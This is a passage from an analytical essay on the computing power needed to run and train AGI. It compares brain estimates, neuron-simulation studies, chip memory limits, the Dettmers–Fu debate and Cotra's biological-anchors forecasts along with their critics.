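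The comparison is persuasive up to a point, but everyone knows that a calculator is for multiplying, whereas nobody can yet say what the cortex is for precisely enough to program it. Only someone with that understanding could achieve the hundredfold saving, so Byrnes's low figure depends on an idea he thinks the field is missing. He seems well aware of this. His list of ways he might be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more begins with the possibility that researchers will miss an important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with brute force.

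One commenter objected that graphics cards reach their rated speeds only on dense grids of numbers, whereas the brain's connections are sparse. Most of a card's operations would be multiplications by zero, and the commenter put the requirement at about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This is a good objection to running a copy of the brain's wiring on a gaming card, but it applies less to Byrnes's argument, because he expects the eventual program to be laid out quite differently.

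In June 2024 he published two corrections about memory. He had estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, and he raised this to 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He also conceded that he had confused the amount of useful information in a brain with the spare capacity it needs for learning. He kept his 75% estimate, which seems a little generous, because 100 gigabytes is about four times what an RTX 4090 can hold and his original argument relied on everything fitting comfortably.

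When Byrnes wrote, 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had given a median estimate that an AI with human-level abilities would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after someone first demonstrates one. That is 3,000 times his bound, or the computing power of about 60 Blackwell processors. He suspected that they were assuming no important improvements in algorithms. If so, the estimates differ largely because his allows for algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

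### How much does one neuron compute?

Neurons are more complicated than spike counting assumes. Their inputs arrive on branches called dendrites, where neighbouring inputs can amplify one another before any signal reaches the cell body.

Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, measured this complexity by finding how large an artificial network must be to imitate one neuron. He and two colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem fed many patterns of incoming spikes to a detailed computer simulation of a large cortical neuron and recorded when it fired. They then trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, whether the neuron would fire. A network with one hidden unit accurately imitated a textbook model neuron, which just adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. Imitating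 the realistic neuron took a network five to eight layers deep. Most of the difference came from NMDA receptors, which are largely responsible for the amplification on the branches. When the team removed these receptors from the simulation, one hidden layer was enough.

*Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, a later paper on dendrites, reports that the seven-layer network has 9.2 million weights. If each weight takes two FLOP every millisecond, simulating one neuron takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and simulating 10¹¹ neurons takes 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith, who had seen an early version of the study, also calculated that it could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. If a brain requires that much, a gaming card falls far short, and even Colossus 2 could run only one or two brains.

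But the size of a successful network gives only an upper limit on the computing the job requires. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the earlier network was a poor match for how neurons work. They designed one that keeps a small set of slowly fading memories. The version with the fewest weights adds up the inputs on each branch before any more complex processing. It matched the same simulated neuron to the same standard with about 8,000 trainable weights.

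The reduction in computing is smaller than the reduction in weights, but still large. The appendix by Spieler and colleagues gives a figure of about 18 million FLOP for each half-second sample. That is roughly 3.7 × 10⁷ FLOP/s for one neuron and 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons, about a 500th of the earlier total. This reduction came from a better guess about how a neuron works and required no new chip.

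The new total is still nearly forty times the top of Carlsmith's main range, and would require more than 700 Blackwell processors. It is probably too high, because it treats every neuron as a large cortical cell, and many neurons have far fewer synapses. But human neurons may do more than the one in the simulation. The review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that a simulated human neuron from the upper cortex could produce about 25 separate amplified signals on its branches at once, compared with 14 for a rat's. Part of a human neuron can also respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which a single textbook model neuron can't do.

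The evidence about single neurons is evidence against running a faithful copy of a brain on a gaming card. It is weaker evidence against running AGI on one, because nobody knows how much of each neuron's complex behaviour matters to thought. Carlsmith notes that neurons are noisy and that many seem redundant, so modelling each one may be unnecessary.

### Designs that need less than a brain, or more

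For some tasks, computers already need much less computing power than a brain has. Byrnes estimates that a neural network can play chess better than any person with fewer than 50 million weights, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Language models are a broader test. A model that uses 100 billion weights on each token needs about 10¹² FLOP/s to produce five tokens a second, a little faster than people talk. That is a tenth of the low end of Carlsmith's main range for the brain. But models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and they can't yet do everything that people can, so an AGI might need much more.

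Some people expect that AGI will eventually need very little computing power. Byrnes quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who wouldn't be surprised if people could fit AGI onto a home computer from 1995 after perhaps a hundred or a thousand years of work. Yudkowsky also thinks a superintelligence could probably do it on an Intel 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts that, because a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he suspects is too little to hold the knowledge needed to get by in a complicated world. The claim about the 1995 computer is close to McCarthy's view of the PDP-10 and about as hard to test.

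An artificial design could also need more computing power than a brain. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to tune nervous systems, and some people expect engineers to take a long time to match the result. Byrnes mostly rejects this and thinks a small team could find the important settings by trial and error. But the first AGI may well be inefficient even if later ones are not, since its builders will want something that works and will probably have a large data centre to run it on.

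None of these estimates shows how to write the program. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that once researchers are on the right track, turning something that looks irrelevant into superintelligence might take 30 person-years of work or less, but he can't say when anyone will get on that track. The record so far suggests that raw speed was not the only obstacle. In 2020 a single data-centre chip, the V100, already reached Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, at 4 × 10¹⁷, was past the top of Carlsmith's main range. More than six years later, nobody has built an AGI on either machine. The estimates may be too low, or training may have cost too much, but if 10¹⁷ operations a second is enough, Fugaku could have run an AGI in 2020 had anyone known how to write the program.

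## Are chips limited by memory, and how much of their capacity goes unused?

The brain comparisons so far have mostly counted arithmetic, but a chip must also fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Fetching is often slower than the arithmetic and nearly always uses more energy. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) report that reading 64 bits from a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while an arithmetic operation on the processor takes a few. Those figures describe an older generation of chips, but they report that moving data still dominates energy use in modern ones.

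Part of the cause is geometry, as a commenter explains under the forum post *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*. A flat chip's capacity for arithmetic grows with its area, while its connections to memory grow with the length of its edge, so doubling each side gives four times the arithmetic but only twice the connections. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, rose 17-fold.

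### Reading a large model once

A Blackwell processor can do about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. Ma and Patterson list eight stacks of memory for this generation, each able to deliver up to 1,254 gigabytes a second, which makes about 10¹³ bytes a second in all. Suppose the chip runs a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte. To produce one token for one user, it needs this much time:

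- Reading every weight once takes 7 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 10¹³ seconds, or 7 milliseconds.
- Multiplying and adding takes 2 × 7 × 10¹⁰ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁵) seconds, or 0.028 milliseconds.

Reading the model's weights from memory takes 250 times as long as the arithmetic. The model writes one token at a time and needs all its weights for each, so the user gets at most about 140 tokens a second. The arithmetic circuits sit idle more than 99% of the time, so doubling their speed would make text generation almost no faster.

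Companies get round this by serving many users together. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to everyone's next token, so with 250 users the reading and the arithmetic would take equally long. But each conversation has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results about the text so far, which the chip has to reread for every new token. By Patel and Singh's figures, the cache for a 4,000-token conversation with the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 takes up 1.3 gigabytes. For 250 users, the caches take up 325 gigabytes, more than four times the size of the weights. Training mostly avoids the problem, because the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights.

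A chip's rated speed is therefore a much better guide to training than to running a single copy of a model. Even so, memory isn't necessarily a serious obstacle. A 100-billion-weight model writing five tokens a second needs only 1/5,000 of a Blackwell chip's arithmetic speed and, at one byte per weight, 1/20 of its memory bandwidth. Counting only arithmetic understates the share of the chip needed by a factor of 250, but the model still fits comfortably on one chip.

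### Brains store and compute in the same place

The brain avoids most of this fetching. A synapse both stores and applies the strength of a connection, so the information is already where the brain uses it. Most synapses are also inactive at any given moment.

A commenter on Byrnes's post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, objected that a gaming card, built for dense grids of numbers, would waste most of its operations on zeros. The commenter's figure of 10¹⁷ operations a second assumes about ten grid entries for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, all updated 100 times a second. The commenter also thought the card would reach its memory bandwidth limit first. At roughly one byte fetched for each useful operation, the program would need 10¹⁴ bytes a second, while an RTX 4090 can read about 10¹². By that estimate, the program would need about 100 cards even if arithmetic took no time.

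Byrnes had argued that bandwidth was ample, because a card could read 100 times a second (ten, after his later correction) through everything he thought a brain stores. He also doubted that a thought requires the brain to search everything it knows, since people often need someone to remind them of things. The commenter replied that a program that stores information compactly isn't necessarily fast. Fast programs often spread their information over far more memory, and the brain may do the same.

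Byrnes answered by comparing the brain to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He estimated that GPT-3 needs about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process a token and learn from it. He guessed that a thought takes 0.3 seconds and that a tenth of the cortex handles language and similar concepts, which comes to 3 × 10¹² FLOP per thought. If the brain used so many synapses to save arithmetic, it should need less arithmetic than GPT-3, but by his figures it needs ten times as much. This is a reasonable reply, but it assumes that one token is roughly equal to one thought, which is little more than a guess. In June 2024 Byrnes acknowledged that memory bandwidth might be a huge constraint. He said his 75% estimate already allowed for that, and he expected future researchers to find ways around it.

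The disagreement is largely about whether a program must store something for every synapse. The computer scientist Nir Shavit assumes in a set of slides that it must. He estimates that the cortex has 300 trillion synapses, which at four bytes each would take 1.2 petabytes (1.2 million gigabytes), and describes it as a petabyte of memory attached to the computing power of a phone. A graphics chip has far more computing power and far less memory. A Blackwell processor with the largest memory stacks that Ma and Patterson list for its generation could hold 384 gigabytes, so storing 1.2 petabytes would take more than 3,000 of them. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a fifth of one Blackwell has enough arithmetic speed. If Shavit is right about storage, a gaming card has far too little memory, though the largest data centres could still hold many brains.

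Engineers might also discover a sparse design that is better than today's networks and find that current chips run it badly. *Harnessing Manycore Processors with Distributed Memory for Accelerated Training* warns that networks using sparsity and recurrence could be more efficient but can't exploit the full potential of today's dominant chips. Existing models use a cruder kind of sparsity called mixture of experts, which divides many of the weights into blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Mixtral, for example, uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion weights at a time. This saves arithmetic, but all the blocks have to stay in memory. A comment in the forum thread *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* quotes the developers of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 256 experts, as saying that their smallest unit for generating text is 320 chips. That is far more hardware than a gaming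 card, but they chose that size to serve large numbers of users, and a single copy could probably run on far fewer chips.

### Dettmers's case that chips and ideas are both running out

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let models work with less precise numbers. In December 2025, Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argued that physical limits will stop AI well short of AGI. His argument runs roughly like this:

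1. Useful computing means bringing distant information together and then transforming it. Smaller transistors make the transforming cheap, but the cost of movement grows with the square of the distance. A processor's large caches, its on-chip stores of data, are slower than its small ones because they are further from the arithmetic circuits. Engineers could easily put 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on one chip, but memory couldn't keep it supplied.
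2. Graphics chips reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then they have relied on improvements that work only once, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, high-bandwidth memory, and numbers of 16, then 8, then 4 bits. Better ways of connecting chips within a rack will run out in 2026 or 2027.
3. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, is "close to physically optimal". It gathers distant information and transforms local information in about the simplest way possible. Other designs tackle the same problem, so they can't gain much.
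4. Steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to provide them, but now companies have to pay for them, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

The engineering evidence supports Dettmers's emphasis on moving data, but his claim about 2018 is harder to judge. He counts high-bandwidth memory as a single improvement, but engineers have kept making it faster for more than a decade. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the memory on Nvidia's V100, a chip from around 2018, could deliver about 1.2 terabytes a second, and the memory on its 2026 Rubin chip can deliver about 16. However, they also find that the price per unit of bandwidth rose by a factor of 1.35 from 2023 to 2025, which fits his point about performance for the money.

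Ma and Patterson also see more room for improvement in chip design than he does. Placing processors close to memory, on separate dies, could give two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. Stacks of flash memory could hold ten times as much data as today's high-bandwidth memory, although flash is slow to respond and wears out with repeated writing. These are still research proposals and won't relieve the current shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which Patel and Singh expect to last until at least the end of 2027.

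The weakest step in Dettmers's argument is the one about the transformer. A design can move information around a chip efficiently and still learn little from each piece of text. Dettmers doesn't calculate how much computing intelligence needs, so he can't rule out a design that moves data less efficiently but needs a thousandth as much training. His claim that changes to attention, the part of the transformer that gathers distant information, bring only minimal gains also seems too strong. Patel and Singh describe a method from DeepSeek that shrinks the key-value cache about tenfold compared with the original form of attention, with equal or better quality. Other methods had already achieved some of that saving, but it came from an idea rather than new hardware, and it relieved the bottleneck that worries him.

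The brain is also evidence that physics permits much better hardware than current chips. In an earlier forum comment, Dettmers wrote that the brain runs on about 20 watts and has a computing density many orders of magnitude higher than any classical computer people will ever be able to design. He thinks silicon could never match this because a chip that dense would overheat and be impossible to manufacture. This is an argument against copying the brain in silicon, but it doesn't show that AGI needs the brain's density.

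His conclusion that AGI will not happen depends partly on a definition that includes physical work, for which he thinks training data will be too expensive. Under a definition limited to cognitive tasks, that part of his argument no longer applies. He does think AI is useful. In January 2026 he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and said that a model had written over 95% of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his dictation. He also accepts that small companies might build the best model if they "innovate beyond scale", which is hard to reconcile with his view that new ideas can bring little further improvement.

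A year later, scaling has not stopped. The largest AI data centre has kept growing, and models improved greatly during 2026. SemiAnalysis (2026), a research firm that tracks the chip industry, counts 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and expects companies to add 50 gigawatts in 2027, about forty times the capacity of Colossus 2's computing equipment. It considers growth in 2028 less certain, but the biggest risk it names for the United States is a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas, which is a political obstacle rather than a physical one. Dettmers's shorter forecast of one year was wrong, while his longer one runs to December 2027. The construction doesn't refute his point about cost, since he predicted that further progress would take enormous spending.

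### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, answered Dettmers within a week in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu also leads work on kernels, the low-level programs that tell a chip how to carry out each operation, at the cloud company Together AI. He mainly argues that developers waste most of the computing power they already have. According to Together AI's summary, *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could theoretically do, and running models often uses less than 10%.

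Fu adds that models are a lagging indicator of hardware. Developers had trained the models of 2025 on older chips, so those models didn't yet reflect what was possible with clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest ones. He was right to expect more from larger clusters, but his argument supports scaling and doesn't show that the chips of 2025 were enough.

Using all of a chip's arithmetic capacity instead of 20% would make training five times faster. Colossus 2 would need about 4 days at full speed, or nearly three weeks at 20%, to do as many operations as went into GPT-6 Astra. Fu also recommends training with 4-bit numbers. If those doubled the speed again, the total gain would be tenfold, in line with the "next order of magnitude" in Together AI's summary. Dettmers accepts that 4-bit numbers help, but thinks they are the last improvement of that kind.

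No large training run is likely to reach 100% utilisation, because chips have to exchange results and wait for one another. Higher utilisation is worth a lot of money, so the remaining waste is probably hard to remove. Trask offers a different explanation in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*. A lab that can train a model in three months for $100 million or in eight months for $10 million will choose the faster option, because falling behind would cost more than the extra $90 million. This explains why labs accept high bills, but it explains idle chips less well, since a lab that doubled its utilisation would also finish sooner. Trask's explanation works for idle chips only if improving the software would delay the start of training by more time than it saves. AI may now reduce that delay. In a January 2026 debate with Dettmers on The MAD Podcast,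 *The End of GPU Scaling?*, Fu said that agents had become good enough to help write kernels.

When companies run models, much of a chip's unused arithmetic capacity isn't available, so they can't count on the twentyfold gain that raising utilisation from 5% to 100% would imply. In the single-user example, the Blackwell chip uses only 0.4% of its arithmetic capacity, and no kernel can fix that while the chip must read every weight for every token. Serving more people at once uses more of that capacity, so each chip can handle more conversations, but it doesn't make any one of them faster. Fu's low utilisation figures for running models are therefore partly evidence for Dettmers's point about memory.

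Even a tenfold gain is small beside the gaps that separate different claims about hardware:

| Comparison | Factor |
|---|---|
| Training at full use instead of 20% | 5 |
| The same, if 4-bit numbers also double the speed | 10 |
| Metaculus forecast for running AGI, against Byrnes's upper bound | 3,000 |
| Colossus 2, against one RTX 5090 gaming card | nearly 4 million |
| One H100, against a PDP-10 | about 2 billion |

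If the largest data centre of 2026 falls short of training AGI by a factor of three, better software could make up the difference. So could waiting for a larger site, since the record for the largest site rises fivefold in about 16 months at the recent rate of growth. The gaming card would need 35,000 years to match GPT-6 Astra's training, and using more of the chip's capacity would not shorten that, because the figure already assumes the card runs at full speed. Trask's title suggests that inefficiency distorts demand for chips by a factor of about a million, but putting idle circuits to work in training can recover a factor of only about five. The rest would have to come from methods that need far less arithmetic.

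## How much computing would it take to train AGI, not just run it?

A brain learns while it runs, so an estimate of its computing speed also suggests how much computing a person does while growing up. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) calculates this for someone who takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, the total is 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

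Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP (6 × 175 billion weights × 300 billion tokens), or a third of a human lifetime's computing if a lifetime is 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra took 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 940 lifetimes. Even if a brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, a lifetime is 10²⁶ FLOP, and OpenAI used nine times that for GPT-6 Astra. Colossus 2 could do 10²⁴ FLOP in about six minutes at its full rated speed. A single RTX 5090 gaming card would take 40 years, compared with the roughly 30 years counted as a lifetime here.

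If training an AGI takes only as much computation as a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, the largest developers have had enough hardware for some time. Nobody has trained one, so either they lack something other than compute or that estimate is too low.

### Two readings of the same shortfall

AI models need far more experience than people do. Cotra calculated that a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 was trained on. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience, and OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 trained on 200. GPT-3 could train on 100 lifetimes of reading with a third of the computation a human brain does in one lifetime only because it did about 300 times less calculation per second of reading than a brain does.

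People who think ideas are the bottleneck see this as evidence that the learning method is at fault. A child becomes generally intelligent on something like 10²⁴ FLOP, while a developer can use 900 times as much and still not get an AGI. On this view, a method as good as the brain's would let developers train AGI on a small fraction of the hardware they already own.

People who favour scale reply that evolution shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, so childhood may be more like fine-tuning than a whole training run. A model starts with random weights, so its training has to replace evolution as well as childhood, and 940 lifetimes may be too few. They can add that larger training runs have kept producing more capable models.

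Both sides assume that current methods get less out of each operation than a brain does. They disagree about whether it will be quicker to improve the methods or to make up for their inefficiency with more computing power, and the lifetime figure can't settle that.

### Six estimates from biology

Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This isn't quite the same as AGI. She first used six "biological anchors" to estimate how much compute training would take with 2020 methods.

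The lifetime anchor starts from 10²⁴ FLOP, but Cotra thought that figure was much too low. Models already needed many lifetimes of data, and babies may be born with some grasp of faces, language and physical objects. She also cited a rough comparison in which human-made things tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. She settled "somewhat arbitrarily" on a thousandfold increase. Then she gave less probability to amounts of computing that companies could already afford, since AlphaStar's training had cost only about $1 million and someone would probably have trained a transformative model if that were enough. This raised the median to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

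Three more anchors assume a neural network that does 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience at human speed. That is ten times Carlsmith's figure, because Cotra expected engineers' designs to be somewhat less efficient than the brain. Judging by existing networks, such a model would have around 3 × 10¹⁴ weights. She estimated from earlier models how many training examples that many weights would need, and multiplied:

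Training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × horizon in seconds × number of examples

The horizon is how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change to it helped. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one learning to run a company. With a horizon of 32 seconds, Cotra's median of 10³¹ FLOP implies about 3 × 10¹³ examples. Her medium horizon is about nine hours and her long one about a year, and each step up multiplies the total by roughly 3,000. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

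The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized running compute but gives the model only 7.5 × 10⁸ weights, one for each byte of the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through compact recipes for brains, a much smaller space than all possible brains, and that researchers might do the same. Cotra doubted that they could find such a recipe quickly.

The evolution anchor is the total computing done by every nervous system since the first neurons appeared about 600 million years (10¹⁶ seconds) ago. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as clever as a nematode, a tiny worm whose neurons do perhaps 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. That gives 10¹⁶ × 10⁴ × 10²¹ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

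| Anchor | Median training compute, with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Cotra's weight | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 11 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 11,000 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 million |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 30 million |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 100 billion |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 100 trillion |

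The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. The last column overstates the remaining gap, because GPT-6 Astra's developers had better methods than were available in 2020.

### How the estimates became dates

In *Biological Anchors*, Cotra assumed that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 (Alexander, 2022) and that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending then doubling every two years. According to Epoch AI's summary, she capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP and assumed that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years.

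Under the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, training would initially require 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. If that requirement halved every two and a half years, it would fall to about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP by 2045. The price of compute would also have halved ten times by then, so a dollar would buy about 10²⁰ FLOP. If the American economy grew at 3% a year, 1% of it would be roughly $400 billion, enough to buy 4 × 10³¹ FLOP. The training run would therefore become affordable around 2045.

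Doing this for every anchor and applying the weights gave a 10% chance of an affordable transformative model by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the estimates of required compute span more than 20 orders of magnitude. Because growth is exponential, an error of a factor of 1,000 moves the date by only about a decade at the growth rates Cotra assumed, but the forecast is very sensitive to those rates.

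### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejects the whole approach through an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. In his 1988 book, Moravec predicted human-level AI around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹³ operations per second. They reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much hardware exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot the first on a graph, but he knew almost nothing about the other two.

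Yudkowsky thinks Cotra repeated the mistake with a different biological quantity. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He expects comparing their computation to be just as useless. He says that if AGI arrives in 2040, its makers will have got there "via some route that you don't know how to take".

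Cotra had allowed for better methods, but only as a steady fall in the compute needed to do the same thing. Yudkowsky thought this missed the largest advances. If methods improved only at her rate, someone using techniques from before 2017 should have been able to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the compute, and someone using techniques from 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He clearly found both ideas absurd. He also thought the error would predictably make her estimate too high, because people gain knowledge over time and rarely lose it, so the compute needed to build AGI keeps falling.

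The energy example is a good one, but it doesn't support his claim about the direction in which biological estimates are wrong. The computing equipment at Colossus 2 can draw about 60 million times as much power as a brain. If compute turns out like energy, a biological estimate could be far too low.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, accepts much of the criticism. He agrees that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by the brute-force route that Cotra costed, and that compute is probably not the only obstacle. He uses the anchors as rough limits. On Cotra's figures, developers could afford some of the largest training runs that anyone has reason to think necessary by 2060, and they would have had 40 years to find something cheaper. He would be mildly surprised if they still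 hadn't built transformative AI by then. He puts the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

An anchor can be an upper bound only if researchers find good methods soon after they have the compute to use them. In a comment quoted in Alexander's 2022 article, Vanessa Kosoy argues that if researchers quickly find the best method for any given amount of compute, they should match biology by the time they have as much compute as biology used, and sooner if biology's method is poor. The raw lifetime figure has already failed as an upper bound, because developers have used hundreds of times as much compute without matching the way a child learns. The evolution figure could still be an upper bound, but it is so high that it rules out very little.

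Yudkowsky also doubted the bound because the brute-force route might never work. He suspected that the GPT design would level off not far beyond GPT-3, however much compute it received. That looks wrong. GPT-6 Astra's training took about 3,000 times as much compute as GPT-3's, and models improved enormously between the two. But developers also changed their methods. For example, they adopted mixture of experts, which Yudkowsky had mentioned as a possible way to make training cheaper but didn't expect to succeed.

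### Why the 2050s now look too late

Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) found most of her forecast's assumptions impressively accurate. AI had improved mainly because companies built larger data centres, as Cotra expected, and her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. The scaling trends had mostly held. Yet by 2026 most forecasts of AGI fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

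Alexander blames the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year. According to Epoch AI, the improvement was about 200% a year, or a factor of three. Compute also grew 3.6-fold a year, making the combined growth 10.7-fold a year, compared with about 3.6-fold under Cotra's assumptions. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230. Faster improvement in methods accounts for a factor of about 65, and faster growth in compute for a factor of less than 4.

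Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two or three years, reasoning that researchers can improve efficiency more easily on a simple benchmark than on a transformative model. Alexander thinks the reverse, because researchers have already made the easy improvements on old tasks and have much more room at the frontier. Her caution explains only part of the error, since even halving every 16 months is an improvement of only 68% a year. She had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model.

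In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander reports that when John Crox tested the correction in 2025 by putting Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version, the date moved to 2030.

This is good evidence that the growth rates were the main reason for the late date, but it doesn't test the anchors, because nobody will know how much compute AGI takes until someone trains it. GPT-6 Astra's training in 2026 was equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, assuming methods improved threefold a year. That is about 70 times the median for the lifetime anchor and a fifteenth of the median for the short-horizon one. The lifetime anchor therefore looks even less likely than the 5% Cotra gave it, while the others remain untested.

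Alexander goes further and says the short horizon is ruled out, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds or hours. But he seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. The tests he cites, from the evaluation group METR, measure how long a task a trained model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how long it takes to get useful feedback during training. A model that learns mostly from predicting the next token may still manage a task that takes a person a day, and Cotra listed this kind of transfer as a reason to think short horizons might be enough. By November 2026, METR's estimate for the best public models had reached 27 hours, which if anything makes the short-horizon anchor more plausible.

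### The response on LessWrong

A critic on the forum LessWrong thought Alexander had been much too kind. The critic thought a forecast should be judged mainly on its date, and that Cotra's was wrong while Yudkowsky's expectation of an earlier one was better. The critic objected most strongly to the averaging, because combining estimates is sensible only if each is a reasonable attempt at the answer, and the computing done by nematodes has no obvious bearing on how people became intelligent. Alexander had replied to this sort of complaint that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one barely changes the date. The critic saw little reason to trust the middle estimates of a method that also produces such extreme ones.

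They also disagreed about whether a new paradigm had arrived. Alexander thought nothing since 2020 was the kind of shift Yudkowsky had predicted. The critic pointed to the models developers introduced in 2024 that reason at length before answering. The critic estimated that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had increased it about a hundredfold, and that longer reasoning compensated for much of the smaller increase. A commenter replied that longer reasoning had provided roughly two years of progress at almost no cost but soon becomes expensive, so it doesn't change the long-run trend much. The critic seems partly right. Cotra's model didn't account for this use of compute, but developers added it to the same kind of network that she was extrapolating.

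A reader commented on Alexander's article that Cotra might have adjusted some other number if a higher rate of algorithmic progress had produced a date that seemed too soon. Alexander thought this unlikely because Cotra had only one suitable study to go on. The reader replied that her 2022 revision had shortened the forecast through several other changes, so she did have room to choose, but neither could show what she would have done.

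### Evolution's share of the bill

The lifetime figure covers only the computing a mind needs to learn once its design exists. It leaves out the work of finding a design, which evolution did for humans and an AI developer still has to do.

The inherited part must be fairly compact. The genome holds about 750 megabytes, while storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take more than 100,000 times as much. The genome is therefore too small to hold an adult's knowledge and must encode something more like a wiring plan and a set of learning rules. This gives some support to the view that AGI is missing a compact idea. But finding a compact design can take a very long search, and Cotra estimates that evolution's search took 10⁴¹ FLOP.

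Training AGI almost certainly doesn't require as much computing as evolution used. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and it used far larger populations than an efficient search would need. AlphaStar's whole training run took less computing than evolution does in a second by Cotra's estimate, yet AlphaStar is much more capable than the first animals with neurons. In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt re-examined the evolution anchor and lowered it to at most 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. However, Cotra's figure covers only nervous systems, and anyone who reran evolution on a computer would need more computing to simulate a world for the animals to live in. Yudkowsky placed the computing needed for training somewhere between that of evolution and that of a childhood, and expected new ideas to move it towards the childhood end.

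A brain learns using about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is decent evidence that existing hardware could train an AGI if someone already had the right design. It tells us very little about how much compute it would take to find that design. If researchers can work it out by reasoning or by studying the brain, the search may need little compute. If they have to test candidates, and each test takes a lifetime's worth of computation, Colossus 2 could in principle test about 90,000 a year, while one gaming card would take 40 years to test a single candidate.

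## Why do some researchers expect scale and data to be enough?

People who expect scale to be enough think researchers already have a learning method general enough to produce AGI, so the search for a design is mostly over. The essay they cite most is by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, although he doesn't share their conclusion.

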